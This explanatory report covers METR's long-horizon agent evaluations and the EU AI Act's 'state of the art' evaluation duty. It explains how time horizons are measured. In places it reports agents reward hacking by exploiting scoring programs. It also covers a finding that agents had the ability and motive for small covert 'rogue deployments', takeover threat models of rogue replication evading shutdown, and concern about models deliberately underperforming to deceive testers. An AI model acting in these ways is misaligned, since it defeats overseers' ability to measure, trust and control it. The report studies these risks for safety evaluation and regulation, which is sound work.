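# Long-Horizon Evaluations of AI Agents and the Legal Standard of the State of the Art

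## What are long-horizon agentic evaluations and what are they for?

A long-horizon agentic evaluation is a test in which an AI system must complete, on its own, a task that would take a skilled person minutes, hours or even weeks. Most of the tasks are technical, such as repairing software, finding a security hole or making a small AI model train faster. AI developers and outside testers use the results to judge how much a system could do without human guidance, and whether that ability makes it or its successors dangerous. The best-known outside tester is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. The tests also matter legally in the European Union, because the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models.

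### Models, agents and scaffolds

The model in these tests is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own, it gives an answer and stops. To keep it working for hours, engineers put a second program around it, called the scaffold or sometimes the harness. The scaffold sends the model a description of the goal and a list of available actions, such as running a command on a computer. The model picks an action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks again. The scaffold must also shorten or drop older material when the record of the work grows too long for the model's context, which is the text it can take in at one time. A model that uses tools step after step in this way is called an agent.

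A test therefore measures the model and the scaffold together. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports a recurring finding that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold. Testers who want to know what a model can do at its best must therefore try out prompts, scaffolds, tools and computing budgets until the model shows its full ability, a process called elicitation. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, which in a safety test is more worrying than making it look stronger.

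A task suite is a fixed collection of tasks, each with instructions, a computer environment to work in and a scoring rule. In 2025 METR used three suites. HCAST has 189 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, AI research and general reasoning. RE-Bench consists of advanced AI research-engineering problems. SWAA is a set of much shorter software tasks, useful mainly for measuring older models.

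### Why not just set an exam?

In an agentic task, unlike an exam question with one answer to check against a key, each action changes the situation for the next, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs an error will complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. Real agents do repair errors, so this calculation is crude, but it suggests why a model can do very well on single questions and still do poorly at a day's work.

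Chen and colleagues describe such failures. The agent loses track of an earlier decision, declares a half-finished repair complete, or drifts away from its original goal. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the organisation's best-known metric, similarly reports that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing steps together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps.

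A long-horizon task takes many hours, and its later steps depend on what was learned in the earlier ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where the organisation keeps its measurements, gives the typical example of debugging a complex system, where each repair uncovers new problems that only make sense to someone who remembers what they have already tried. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each take one.

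"Long" also refers to the time a task takes people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is roughly how long people take to complete tasks on which an agent succeeds half the time. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent worked for two hours without help. The people in the comparison are more like new hires or freelancers who have never seen the project than employees who know it well.

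### One task from start to finish

In November 2025, METR reported on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, then a new coding model from OpenAI. One of the tasks was to write a program that tells its user when and where to go stargazing. METR estimated that a skilled programmer would need more than 20 hours to do this.

The agent receives a written specification of the program and works in a computer environment that the testers have prepared. It writes code, runs it, reads the output and revises over many steps until it submits a solution or reaches a limit. Testers limit both time and tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. METR allowed this model 32 million tokens per attempt on its main suite, its largest budget up to then, and saw only modest gains beyond the first five million. When an agent has nearly used up its budget, it gets a reminder to submit what it has.

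People scored the stargazing program by hand. The final version of the model made two attempts and an earlier version made three. All five failed, though one got notably further than the older GPT-5 had. Each version made the same number of attempts at a second project of similar size, a text-based adventure game. Those all failed too, and METR noted no partial success. Ten failures on two tasks are weak general evidence. METR acknowledged that it had very few tasks of this length, and that its short descriptions would also fit versions that take a person less than 20 hours.

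Most tasks in METR's main suite have a success criterion that a program can check, which makes it practical to run each task six times, or about a thousand runs for one model. However, an agent can get a high score by exploiting the scoring program without completing the task, which is known as reward hacking. METR therefore uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for signs of cheating in the records of the runs, and several human reviewers then decide on the suspicious ones. A thousand runs take about a day in principle, but the process takes at least one to two weeks because the testing software breaks or a task turns out to need repair.

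### Where the practice came from

METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. OpenAI gave ARC early access to GPT-4 so that the team could assess whether the model was able to copy itself and acquire resources without human help. ARC published a note on its work with GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude on 17 March 2023, and the note is still on METR's *Research* page. The set-up was the same one that testers use now. A scaffold gave the model a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and returned the result of each action. A human overseer watched and could step in.

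METR's *Updates* page lists the later dates. ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and it took the name METR on 4 December. Twelve days later it was offering bounties for hard and varied tasks, a fairly good sign that such tasks were scarce. In May 2024 it was hiring engineers for a new project on evaluating AI research ability, and the time-horizon paper followed in March 2025.

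METR wanted these measurements because of two dangers that it treats as precursors of an AI takeover. One, which it calls AI R&D automation, is that AI systems make AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without AI assistance, or set off a rapid explosion of capability in some other way. Such a jump could create or worsen a range of risks if someone stole the systems or handled them carelessly. The other is rogue replication, in which AI systems, independently of humans, acquire and keep the money and computers they need to run and evade attempts to shut them down.

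Long tasks are relevant to both dangers because research engineering consists largely of multi-hour projects, and an AI system that had to sustain itself would need to carry out complex operations reliably for a long time while people tried to stop it. Both dangers can also arise inside a company before it releases anything. For this reason, METR asked in 2025 about both the finished model and what the developer might build in the months after it.

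### From a score to a judgement of risk

The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report shows how METR got from a test result to a statement about danger. METR first estimated the model's 50% time horizon across 170 tasks at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, so the new model was roughly on the trend of earlier years.

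METR then made a deliberately pessimistic projection of this figure six months ahead. It resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible growth rates and starting points for OpenAI's models. It moved the starting point back 60 days, in case OpenAI had been using an equally capable model internally before the release. METR took the 97.5th percentile of these projections, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured value. Because other extrapolation methods would give different numbers, METR used a rounder upper bound of 20 hours.

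Finally, METR considered whether an agent with a 20-hour horizon could bring about either danger, relying much more on judgement than on statistics. For research automation, it reasoned that a person still has to read, correct and understand an agent's code. METR thought that, in at least some areas, this would likely take more than a tenth of the time that writing the code would have taken. In that case, even an agent that writes instantly could not make an engineer ten times as fast. A tenfold gain would require engineering to run almost without oversight, and METR did not expect agents to be reliable enough for that. It expected the 80% time horizon to be around a quarter of the 50% time horizon. Rogue replication seemed even more remote, because agents would have to work reliably against opponents such as the police and fraud investigators.

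METR also relied on evidence from outside the tests. Agents that solved hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In early 2025 METR had found that AI made experienced open-source developers little or no more productive. It therefore treated test results as a rough upper limit on real-world ability, and concluded that the risk of a takeover by OpenAI's agents over the following six months was very low, provided that the trend held. The conclusion did not cover misuse by people, or sabotage by agents inside the company, a risk METR had found hard to delimit.

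Several of the premises came from OpenAI. The company stated that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's relevant capabilities, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, that METR had received any tools or elicitation techniques known to improve performance drastically, and that OpenAI knew of no evidence directly against METR's core results. It also supplied confidential information in support of the 20-hour bound. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR said this review changed none of its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

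Given those premises, the conclusion did not depend much on the exact measurement. When METR counted the cheating runs as successes and also removed seven faulty tasks, the horizon rose to 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from concerning. An error by a factor of two matters much more once agents come close to being dangerous.

The assessment dates from November 2025, and the six months it covered ended in the spring of 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), by a member of METR's staff, put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in March, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The projection covered only OpenAI's models, so this estimate does not test it directly, but the best public agents had come near the projection's worst case slightly early. In June, METR (2026) estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at either 11.3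 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts to cheat, and considered neither figure robust. METR still judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, partly because of other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

Conclusions about risk have also changed. After studying the most capable internal models of four companies early in 2026, METR found that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or protected it against a determined shutdown. In November METR assessed the pace of work at Anthropic. Its main finding, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that capabilities were advancing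 at roughly twice their earlier rate, probably mainly because AI was doing AI research. This figure describes the rate of progress, so it does not translate directly into the tenfold speed-up of researchers in the 2025 threat model. Outsiders also cannot check much of the assessment, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to the opening note of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

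The tests are changing along with the agents. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has added more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than those in the original suite. The title of the update itself, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), ends with the remark that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure". But the AI Act calls for model evaluations under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which presupposes a settled practice that a court or regulator could point to. Can a method that is about three years old, and whose tasks and results change within months, serve as a legal standard?

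## What must an evaluation method show to count as state of the art in law?

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025 to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". Roughly, these are models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in capability and could do large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. Paragraph 1(a) requires providers to evaluate these models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Act does not define any of the terms in that phrase. The requirements that methods be standardised and state of the art are also in tension, because a method usually becomes standardised only after it has stopped being new.

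### Article 55(1)(a) word by word

A protocol is a written procedure for carrying out a test. It is "standardised" in the strict sense if a recognised standards body has adopted it, and in a looser sense if testers follow the same procedure every time, so that others can compare the results. The looser reading is more convincing. The Act has a separate term, "harmonised standard", for a formal standard that a European standards organisation drafts at the European Commission's request, and that term appears in the next paragraph of the article. The strict reading would also have left providers with little to follow when the duty began, because the Commission's standardisation request concerns high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

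In a long-horizon evaluation, the "tools" would include the task suite, the computer environment, the scaffold and the scoring program. The English wording is unclear on whether the tools must also be standardised or only up to date. The ambiguity matters most for scaffolds, which testers often write themselves and adapt to each model.

Article 55 of the Act uses the phrase "reflecting the state of the art", which is a little weaker than the "generally acknowledged state of the art" in Article 8, on high-risk systems. The European Commission repeats the Article 8 wording in its request. The absence of "generally acknowledged" from Article 55 suggests that an evaluation method can qualify before most experts have accepted it. This inference is weak, because the legislators added the rules on general-purpose models late in the negotiations and may not have matched the wording with care.

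The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks". A test that ranks coding assistants accurately could therefore still fail this requirement if its results had no bearing on those risks.

### How providers prove compliance

Article 55(2) gives providers three ways to show that they comply. If they follow a harmonised standard, the law presumes that they have met their obligations as far as the standard covers them. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, notes in a brief on high-risk systems that this presumption depends on the standard being published in the EU's Official Journal. Until a harmonised standard exists, providers may rely on a code of practice. Those who use neither must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

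The existing code dates from July 2025. Article 55(2) attaches a "presumption of conformity" only to harmonised standards, although CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that the code's signatories benefit from it too. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), who drafted the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, state there that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission nonetheless tells providers, on a web page credited to the European Union (2025), that they can rely on the chapter. The lack of a presumption will matter mainly if the Commission comes to think a signatory's tests were not good enough.

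Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to act on such a view. It can evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also demand documents and information under Article 91 of the Act and order corrective measures under Article 93. The unit that does the evaluating is small, with 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

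The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Enforcement is only four months old, so there is very little evidence of how the Commission reads "state of the art" in practice, and the Code is the best available guide.

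### The Code's definition and its demands on evaluations

Samwald and colleagues define the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is whatever providers of such models accept at the time as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risks. In notes on a model safety framework, METR (2025) accordingly reads the Code as requiring developers to meet and exceed best practices. It is reasonable to ask for more than best practice because only a handful of companies build these models, and careless testing would count as best practice if all of them tested that way.

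Taken literally, though, the definition is too broad because it doesn't require that a method work. The forefront of research includes methods that one team published last week and nobody has repeated.

That condition is in the Code's rules on evaluations. Signatories promise "at least state-of-the-art" model evaluations, using methods appropriate to the model and the risk. Examples include question-and-answer sets, task-based evaluations, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. The Code also lists capabilities from which systemic risks can arise, including autonomous operation, long-horizon planning, self-replication and automating AI research. Long-horizon evaluations are an obvious way to test for several of these, but the Code does not require METR's time horizon or any other specific test.

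An appendix then sets conditions for the full risk assessment that a provider must carry out before it releases a model. (Lighter checks during development are exempt.) The first condition is rigour, which has three parts:

- **Internal validity** means that the results are as accurate as possible within the test itself. A provider might show this with large enough samples, repeated runs under varied conditions, close reading of the records of the runs, and precautions against test material leaking into training.
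- **External validity** means that the results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. Here the provider might document how the test environment differs from the real one.
- **Reproducibility** means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. Independent repetition is one way to show it. Another is to hand enough of the code, data and methods to the AI Office securely, so a confidential test can also qualify.

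Elicitation must also be at least state of the art. Testers must minimise the risk that they fail to draw out the model's full ability or that the model deceives them, for example by deliberately doing badly. Samwald and colleagues mention adjusting the computing budget, scaffold, tools and prompts, and training the model further. At a minimum, they say, the effort must match what relevant malicious users could achieve, and the set-up must match the model's expected use, including comparable scaffolds. A test in a bare scaffold is therefore inadequate if customers will run the model in a strong commercial one.

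The rules on resources require evaluation teams to have technical skill, knowledge of the risk in question, and suitable access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety restrictions. For most risks and methods, at least 20 business days is appropriate for preparing, running and analysing the tests. Teams must have enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and engineers must have time to find software bugs that make a model look weaker than it is. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to or safer than one already judged safe, or the provider has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator.

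Finally, the provider reports to the AI Office how it ran and scored each relevant evaluation, how it elicited the model's capabilities, and how the scores compare with human baselines where these exist. It also includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. On request, it must be able to justify its choice of a state-of-the-art method. These requirements do much to tighten the loose definition, but they bind only signatories. A court applying Article 55 to other providers would need another account of what "state of the art" means, and the most developed one comes from German law.

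### The three-tier scale

In December 1972 German authorities granted the first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, and the owner of a farm less than a mile away sued. The suit led to *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), in which the German Federal Constitutional Court decided how precise a law on technical safety has to be. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every precaution necessary in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. A lower court thought that parliament should have set more concrete criteria. The Constitutional Court disagreed, and in its reasoning distinguished three levels of technique that a law can refer to.

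| Level | What it refers to | What a court or agency must do |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | Solutions that most practitioners accept and have tried in the field | Find out the majority opinion |
| State of the art | Advanced technique, with no need for general recognition | Establish and assess the technical facts itself |
| State of science and technology | Current scientific knowledge | Keep up with research as well as practice |

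The lowest level is the easiest to apply, but it lags behind new technology. The middle level avoids much of that delay but is harder for judges to apply, because they can no longer settle a dispute by finding the majority view. At the top level, safety takes priority over convenience. For example, authorities may license a nuclear plant only if they can practically rule out the hazards in line with the state of science and technology, according to *Constitution and Laws*, a page by the German environment ministry (BMUV).

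The Court accepted that such open terms shift part of the legislature's work to agencies and courts. It tolerated some legal uncertainty because, in its view, a safety standard fixed by parliament in rigid rules would hold back technical development and leave people less well protected. The same argument can be used to defend the open wording of Article 55, since a protocol written into the Act in 2024 would already be badly out of date.

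Article 55 fits best in the middle of this scale. Its wording does not require general acknowledgement, so it sits above the lowest level. The Code's phrase "forefront of relevant research" seems closer to the top level, but Article 55 also requires standardised protocols, and a procedure that exists only in a new research paper hardly meets that requirement.

### Advanced technique or consolidated findings?

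Germany's Federal Immission Control Act, the main statute on air pollution and noise, defines the middle level. The current text, in force since 25 June 2026, appears in Gewerbeaufsicht Baden-Württemberg's *Bundes-Immissionsschutzgesetz* (2013). Under section 3(6), the state of the art is the stage of development of advanced processes, equipment or operating methods at which a measure's practical suitability for a stated purpose, such as limiting emissions or keeping a plant safe, appears assured. Bayerisches Landesamt für Umwelt's *Kriterien zur Bestimmung des Standes der Technik* (2019) explains that, under an annex, authorities must also weigh the effort of a measure against its benefit for plants of the type in question.

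The statute's requirement of assured practical suitability is consistent with Kalkar, in which the Constitutional Court said that the state of the art does not require practical confirmation. Good trial results can make it reasonably certain that a device will work before it has a record of everyday use.

Standards organisations define the state of the art differently, as a developed stage of technical capability at a given time, "based on the relevant consolidated findings of science, technology and experience". This definition is in EN 45020, the European standard for the vocabulary of standardisation, which adopts the text of an international guide, according to DIN's catalogue entry *Standardization and related activities* (2007). Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, reproduces the wording in its entry *state of the art* (2013).

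Under the German statute, the state of the art therefore depends mainly on whether an advanced technique works for its purpose, while under EN 45020 it depends on how settled the knowledge behind the technique is. A method can meet one standard and fail the other. If a laboratory develops a new agent evaluation and validates it thoroughly, its practical suitability might appear assured, but the findings are not consolidated until others have repeated the work. Conversely, researchers may understand an old test extremely well, but it is no longer advanced for judging new models once the best agents solve nearly every task, a state known as saturation.

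Neither text determines what Article 55 means. The Court of Justice of the EU gives terms in EU law their own meaning, uniform across the member states, and no national doctrine binds it. Lawyers still turn to the German material, partly because EU law offers so little guidance. *Standardization and the state of the art*, by KAN, a German body that works on standards for safety at work, notes that the relevant EU product safety legislation does not define the term. The German version of Article 55 also shares the expression *Stand der Technik* with the Immission Control Act, though all the language versions have equal authority.

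A court could reach much the same result by applying EU guidance instead of Kalkar. According to KAN, the guide to the EU's Machinery Directive treats a technical solution as state of the art if it uses the most effective means, at a cost that is reasonable given the seriousness of the harm, and is generally available on the market. Manufacturers need not adopt solutions that are still in development.

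### Five criteria

No single text contains a complete test for evaluation methods, but together they support five criteria:

1. The method is advanced. It is among the most effective ways of finding the risk in question, compared with what exists now.
2. Someone has shown that it works for its purpose. For Article 55, that means its results say something reliable about systemic risk. Practical suitability in the German statute and external validity in the Code both come down to this.
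3. It is available in practice. A provider can obtain the method and run it at a cost in proportion to the danger.
4. It rests on consolidated findings, which more than one group has examined and preferably repeated.
5. The specification is good enough to check. An outsider can tell whether a provider followed the method, and can expect a consistent result. This is what the word "standardised" adds.

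The first and fourth criteria conflict somewhat, because the newest method rarely has the most settled evidence. A fair way to combine them is to ask for the most advanced method whose findings have had time to settle, even if that time is short in a fast-moving field.

The wet limestone scrubber, a pollution control technique, meets all five requirements. It passes the exhaust gas of a coal-fired boiler through a spray of limestone and water, which absorbs sulphur dioxide. Worldly's guidance for factories gives it as an example of a best available technique. Scrubbers are decades old but still count as advanced because they remain among the most effective means of removing sulphur dioxide. Anyone can confirm that they work by measuring the gas before and after. Manufacturers sell them, and the cost is reasonable for a large power station, though not for every small boiler. The chemistry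 is settled. For the specification, German law draws on EU documents that describe such techniques, how to monitor them, and the range of emissions to expect under stated conditions.

By contrast, a promising new filter that had run only in a pilot plant would fail the third criterion and probably the fourth. The Gewerbeaufsicht Baden-Württemberg text classes such filters separately as *Zukunftstechniken* (future techniques), which could outperform the existing state of the art once in commercial use.

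An evaluation method will have trouble meeting the second criterion because no instrument can independently measure how dangerous an AI model is, the way a gas analyser can check a scrubber. The evidence has to be indirect, such as how well test results predict what agents do in real work.

### A kind of evaluation, a protocol or a score?

Whether long-horizon evaluations meet the criteria depends on whether one is assessing the general kind of evaluation, a particular protocol, or a score.

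If long-horizon evaluation as a general method is state of the art, a provider whose model might act autonomously would have to test it on long tasks or explain how some other method reveals the same risks. This obligation would last because it does not depend on any one task suite. The weak point is the fifth criterion, because a provider could choose easy tasks, a poor scaffold and a small budget and still say that it had run a long-horizon evaluation.

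A particular protocol specifies those choices. METR's measurement of the 50% time horizon, for instance, combines a given task suite with a scaffold, a token budget, a number of attempts and a rule for handling runs in which the agent cheated. Of the candidates, a protocol is the closest to the wording of Article 55, and an outsider can check whether a provider has followed it. But protocols become outdated, and this can happen within months if agents become too capable for the tasks to measure. A legal reference to "METR's method" would therefore have to specify the version.

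Article 55(1)(a) concerns how providers measure, so its state-of-the-art standard applies to evaluation methods and not to scores, such as a time horizon of 20 hours. Scores can still matter legally as thresholds, and the Code uses them that way in two places. First, signatories must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, and decide what each tier requires. They choose and justify these tiers themselves. Second, signatories may treat a model as no more dangerous than an earlier, safe one if, among other conditions, it scores no higher on relevant state-of-the-art benchmarks. Here the score counts only relative to the earlier model's. Samwald and colleagues do not set a number of hours at which an agent becomes too dangerous to release.

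Such a limit would be hard to set. A limit of 20 hours would have fallen between METR's low and high estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, so applying it would have required a rule on how to count attempts to cheat. The German statute includes measurement rules for its emission values, which are averages over a set period under normal operation and specified reference conditions.

Evidence against one candidate need not count against the others. If agents solve every task in a suite, that protocol is no longer useful, but testers can build a harder suite of the same kind. If a better scaffold doubles the measured horizon, the old score underestimated the model's full ability, and the protocol may need only a new rule on elicitation. The kind of evaluation itself would be in doubt only if success on long test tasks were a poor predictor of what agents can do outside the tests.

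## How is a time horizon measured?

A legal text that named METR's 50% time horizon as a protocol would adopt a series of choices about tasks, people and statistics. METR fits a curve relating the agent's success on each task to the time humans take to complete it, then finds the task length at which the success rate falls to one half. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the procedure. METR has since revised the task suite and the statistics.

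### Choosing the tasks

The 2025 suite had 170 tasks. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. The range has to be wide because fitting the curve requires some tasks that a model nearly always completes and some that it nearly always fails.

SWAA supplies 66 tasks that take a person up to 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. HCAST supplies 97 longer ones. In one, which takes about a minute, the agent looks up a simple fact on Wikipedia. In another, which takes nearly an hour, it writes a script to convert data from one format to another and has to infer the conversion rules from examples. The other seven tasks come from RE-Bench, and all count as eight hours long.

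A version of GPT-3 completed 65% of SWAA and none of HCAST. Kwa and colleagues drafted 71 SWAA tasks before running any model on them, to avoid tailoring the tasks to the models. They then removed the five that more than one person had failed.

Because the tasks are scored automatically, they exclude most work whose quality takes judgement to assess. They are also self-contained, and very few penalise a single mistake.

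### Timing people

Time horizons are measured against a human baseline, which is the time or score of skilled people on the same task. For HCAST and RE-Bench, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They worked in the same computer environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. On HCAST, they earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others on the same task.

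The usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every measurement, so METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks in a web application that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer.

RE-Bench fixes the time and lets the score vary, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement. People get eight hours to score as high as they can. An agent passes if it reaches the average score of the people who spent between seven and nine hours.

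Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks, those in HCAST and RE-Bench, succeeded.

The time people take also depends on things other than the difficulty of the work. After watching 50 of the recordings, Kwa and colleagues reported that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Times also vary greatly depending on who does the task. Contractors who attempted a few repairs to METR's own software took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

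### From several attempts to one number

Fitting the curve requires a single human time for each task. If several people succeeded, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half, so a single very slow person has less influence. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it predicted the agents' success better. In a later note for METR, one of the paper's main authors estimated that ordinary averages would make the human times about 25% longer.

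METR leaves people's failed attempts out of this calculation, partly because estimating how people's success depends on the time they spend would take many more attempts per task. Kwa and colleagues also thought that many people had failed for reasons that do not apply to an AI model. Some lacked the right expertise or got bored, and the pay scheme gave people a reason to guess quickly, or to give up early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more.

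But some of the failures surely did reflect difficulty. To that extent, the human times are too short and the agents' horizons are too low. The human times are most understated for the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. An outside reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%.

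Kwa and colleagues also calculated a 50% horizon for the human participants, as if they were an agent. It was only about an hour and a half, although METR had paid them for up to eight hours per task. They attribute this mostly to the incentives, which is plausible. Still, a two-hour horizon does not simply mean that an agent is as good as a person with two hours.

When a task has no successful attempt to time, METR estimates the human time from trial runs by people testing the task and from the times for similar tasks. In the 2025 suite, 21 tasks had only such an estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the share is 29% in the later suite of 228 tasks. The estimates are most common among the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring current models. When METR (2026) released the larger suite in January, it had measured human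 times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

Both the measured times and the estimates are rough. A later analysis by METR suggests that 80% of single human attempts take within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four. Averaging helps when several people have completed a task, but Nguyen and Fithian put the typical number of attempts per task at about four, and some of those fail.

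### Running the agent

Before the test, METR chooses and adjusts the scaffold on a separate set of tasks, so that the scaffold is not fitted to the test tasks. The agent then gets the same instructions and tools as the people did. It attempts every task several times, because a model can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Kwa and colleagues used eight runs per task, and METR now uses six.

METR records each run as a pass or a failure. Many tasks allow only those two results, but others are scored on a scale. For these METR sets a pass mark, which in HCAST is the target that the human baseliners were also trying to reach. An agent that falls just short gets no credit. When Kwa and colleagues used the raw scores instead, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from just under one hour to nearly two. They kept the pass mark because on most tasks an agent can average half the available points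 more easily than it can match a person half the time.

After the review for reward hacking, METR corrects the scores where necessary. A scoring program alone would miss some of the cheating. In one RE-Bench task, models sometimes used forbidden programming functions indirectly, which the program could not detect, though Kwa and colleagues say this made no meaningful difference to their results.

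### Fitting the curve

For each agent, METR now has a list of tasks with a human time and a success rate for each. It summarises the list with this model:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and the slope β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t = h, the two logarithms cancel and σ(0) = 0.5, so h is the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success.

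Because of the logarithms, the prediction depends on ratios of time rather than differences. Lengthening a task from one minute to two lowers the predicted odds of success by the same factor as lengthening it from ten hours to twenty. On an ordinary scale of minutes, the few longest tasks would outweigh all the others.

METR knows t for every task and searches for the values of h and β that make the observed results most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. This method heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out to be wrong. If the curve gives a task a 99.9% chance of success and the agent fails, the penalty is ten times as large as for a failure at 50%. A few failures on very easy tasks can therefore flatten the whole curve.

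The model is related to item response theory, which test designers use to score school and aptitude tests. They estimate a question's difficulty from the answers, whereas METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. This gives results in minutes or hours, which people understand, and testing a new agent does not change the scores of the old ones. However, METR has to assume that tasks which take people longer are also harder for agents, which is only roughly true.

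METR gives less weight to tasks that closely resemble each other. For example, in one group of HCAST tasks, the agent has to make crossword puzzles of different sizes, and an agent that can make one can probably make several. METR calls such a group a task family and weights each task in a family of n tasks by 1/√n, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. This is a compromise between treating the 16 as independent and treating them as a single task.

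### A worked example

Suppose an agent has a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6, using natural logarithms. For a 30-minute task, log 120 − log 30 is log 4, or about 1.39. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 0.83, and σ(0.83) is about 0.70, so the agent should succeed 70% of the time. For a 480-minute task, which is four times as long as the horizon, the same calculation gives −0.83 and a predicted success rate of 30%.

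To find the horizon for any other success rate p, one solves the equation for t:

t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 0.8, the bracket is 1/4. With h = 120 and β = 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon. With a slope of 1, it would be 30 minutes. The table compares the two slopes for agents with the same 50% horizon of two hours.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success with β = 0.6 | Predicted success with β = 1 |
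|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 90% | 98% |
| 12 minutes | 80% | 91% |
| 30 minutes | 70% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 30% | 20% |

Both slopes are realistic. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6.

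The 80% horizon is therefore not a separate measurement, because the model has only two adjustable numbers for each agent and the same slope has to fit both easy and hard tasks. According to the note for METR, an agent that gets better at hard tasks can get a lower 80% horizon. This happens because the improvement flattens its curve, even though the agent does no worse on any task.

The slope's value depends on the base of the logarithm, so anyone who reports the slope also needs to state the base. Nguyen and Fithian write the model with base 2, which changes the slope of 0.6 to about 0.42 but leaves the curve and the horizons the same.

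### What the confidence interval covers

METR publishes each horizon with a 95% confidence interval, which it calculates by bootstrapping. This method imitates a fresh sample by drawing repeatedly from the existing data. METR draws task families at random, allowing the same family to come up more than once. It draws tasks within those families and runs within those tasks in the same way, then fits the curve again to get a new horizon. It repeats this process many times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

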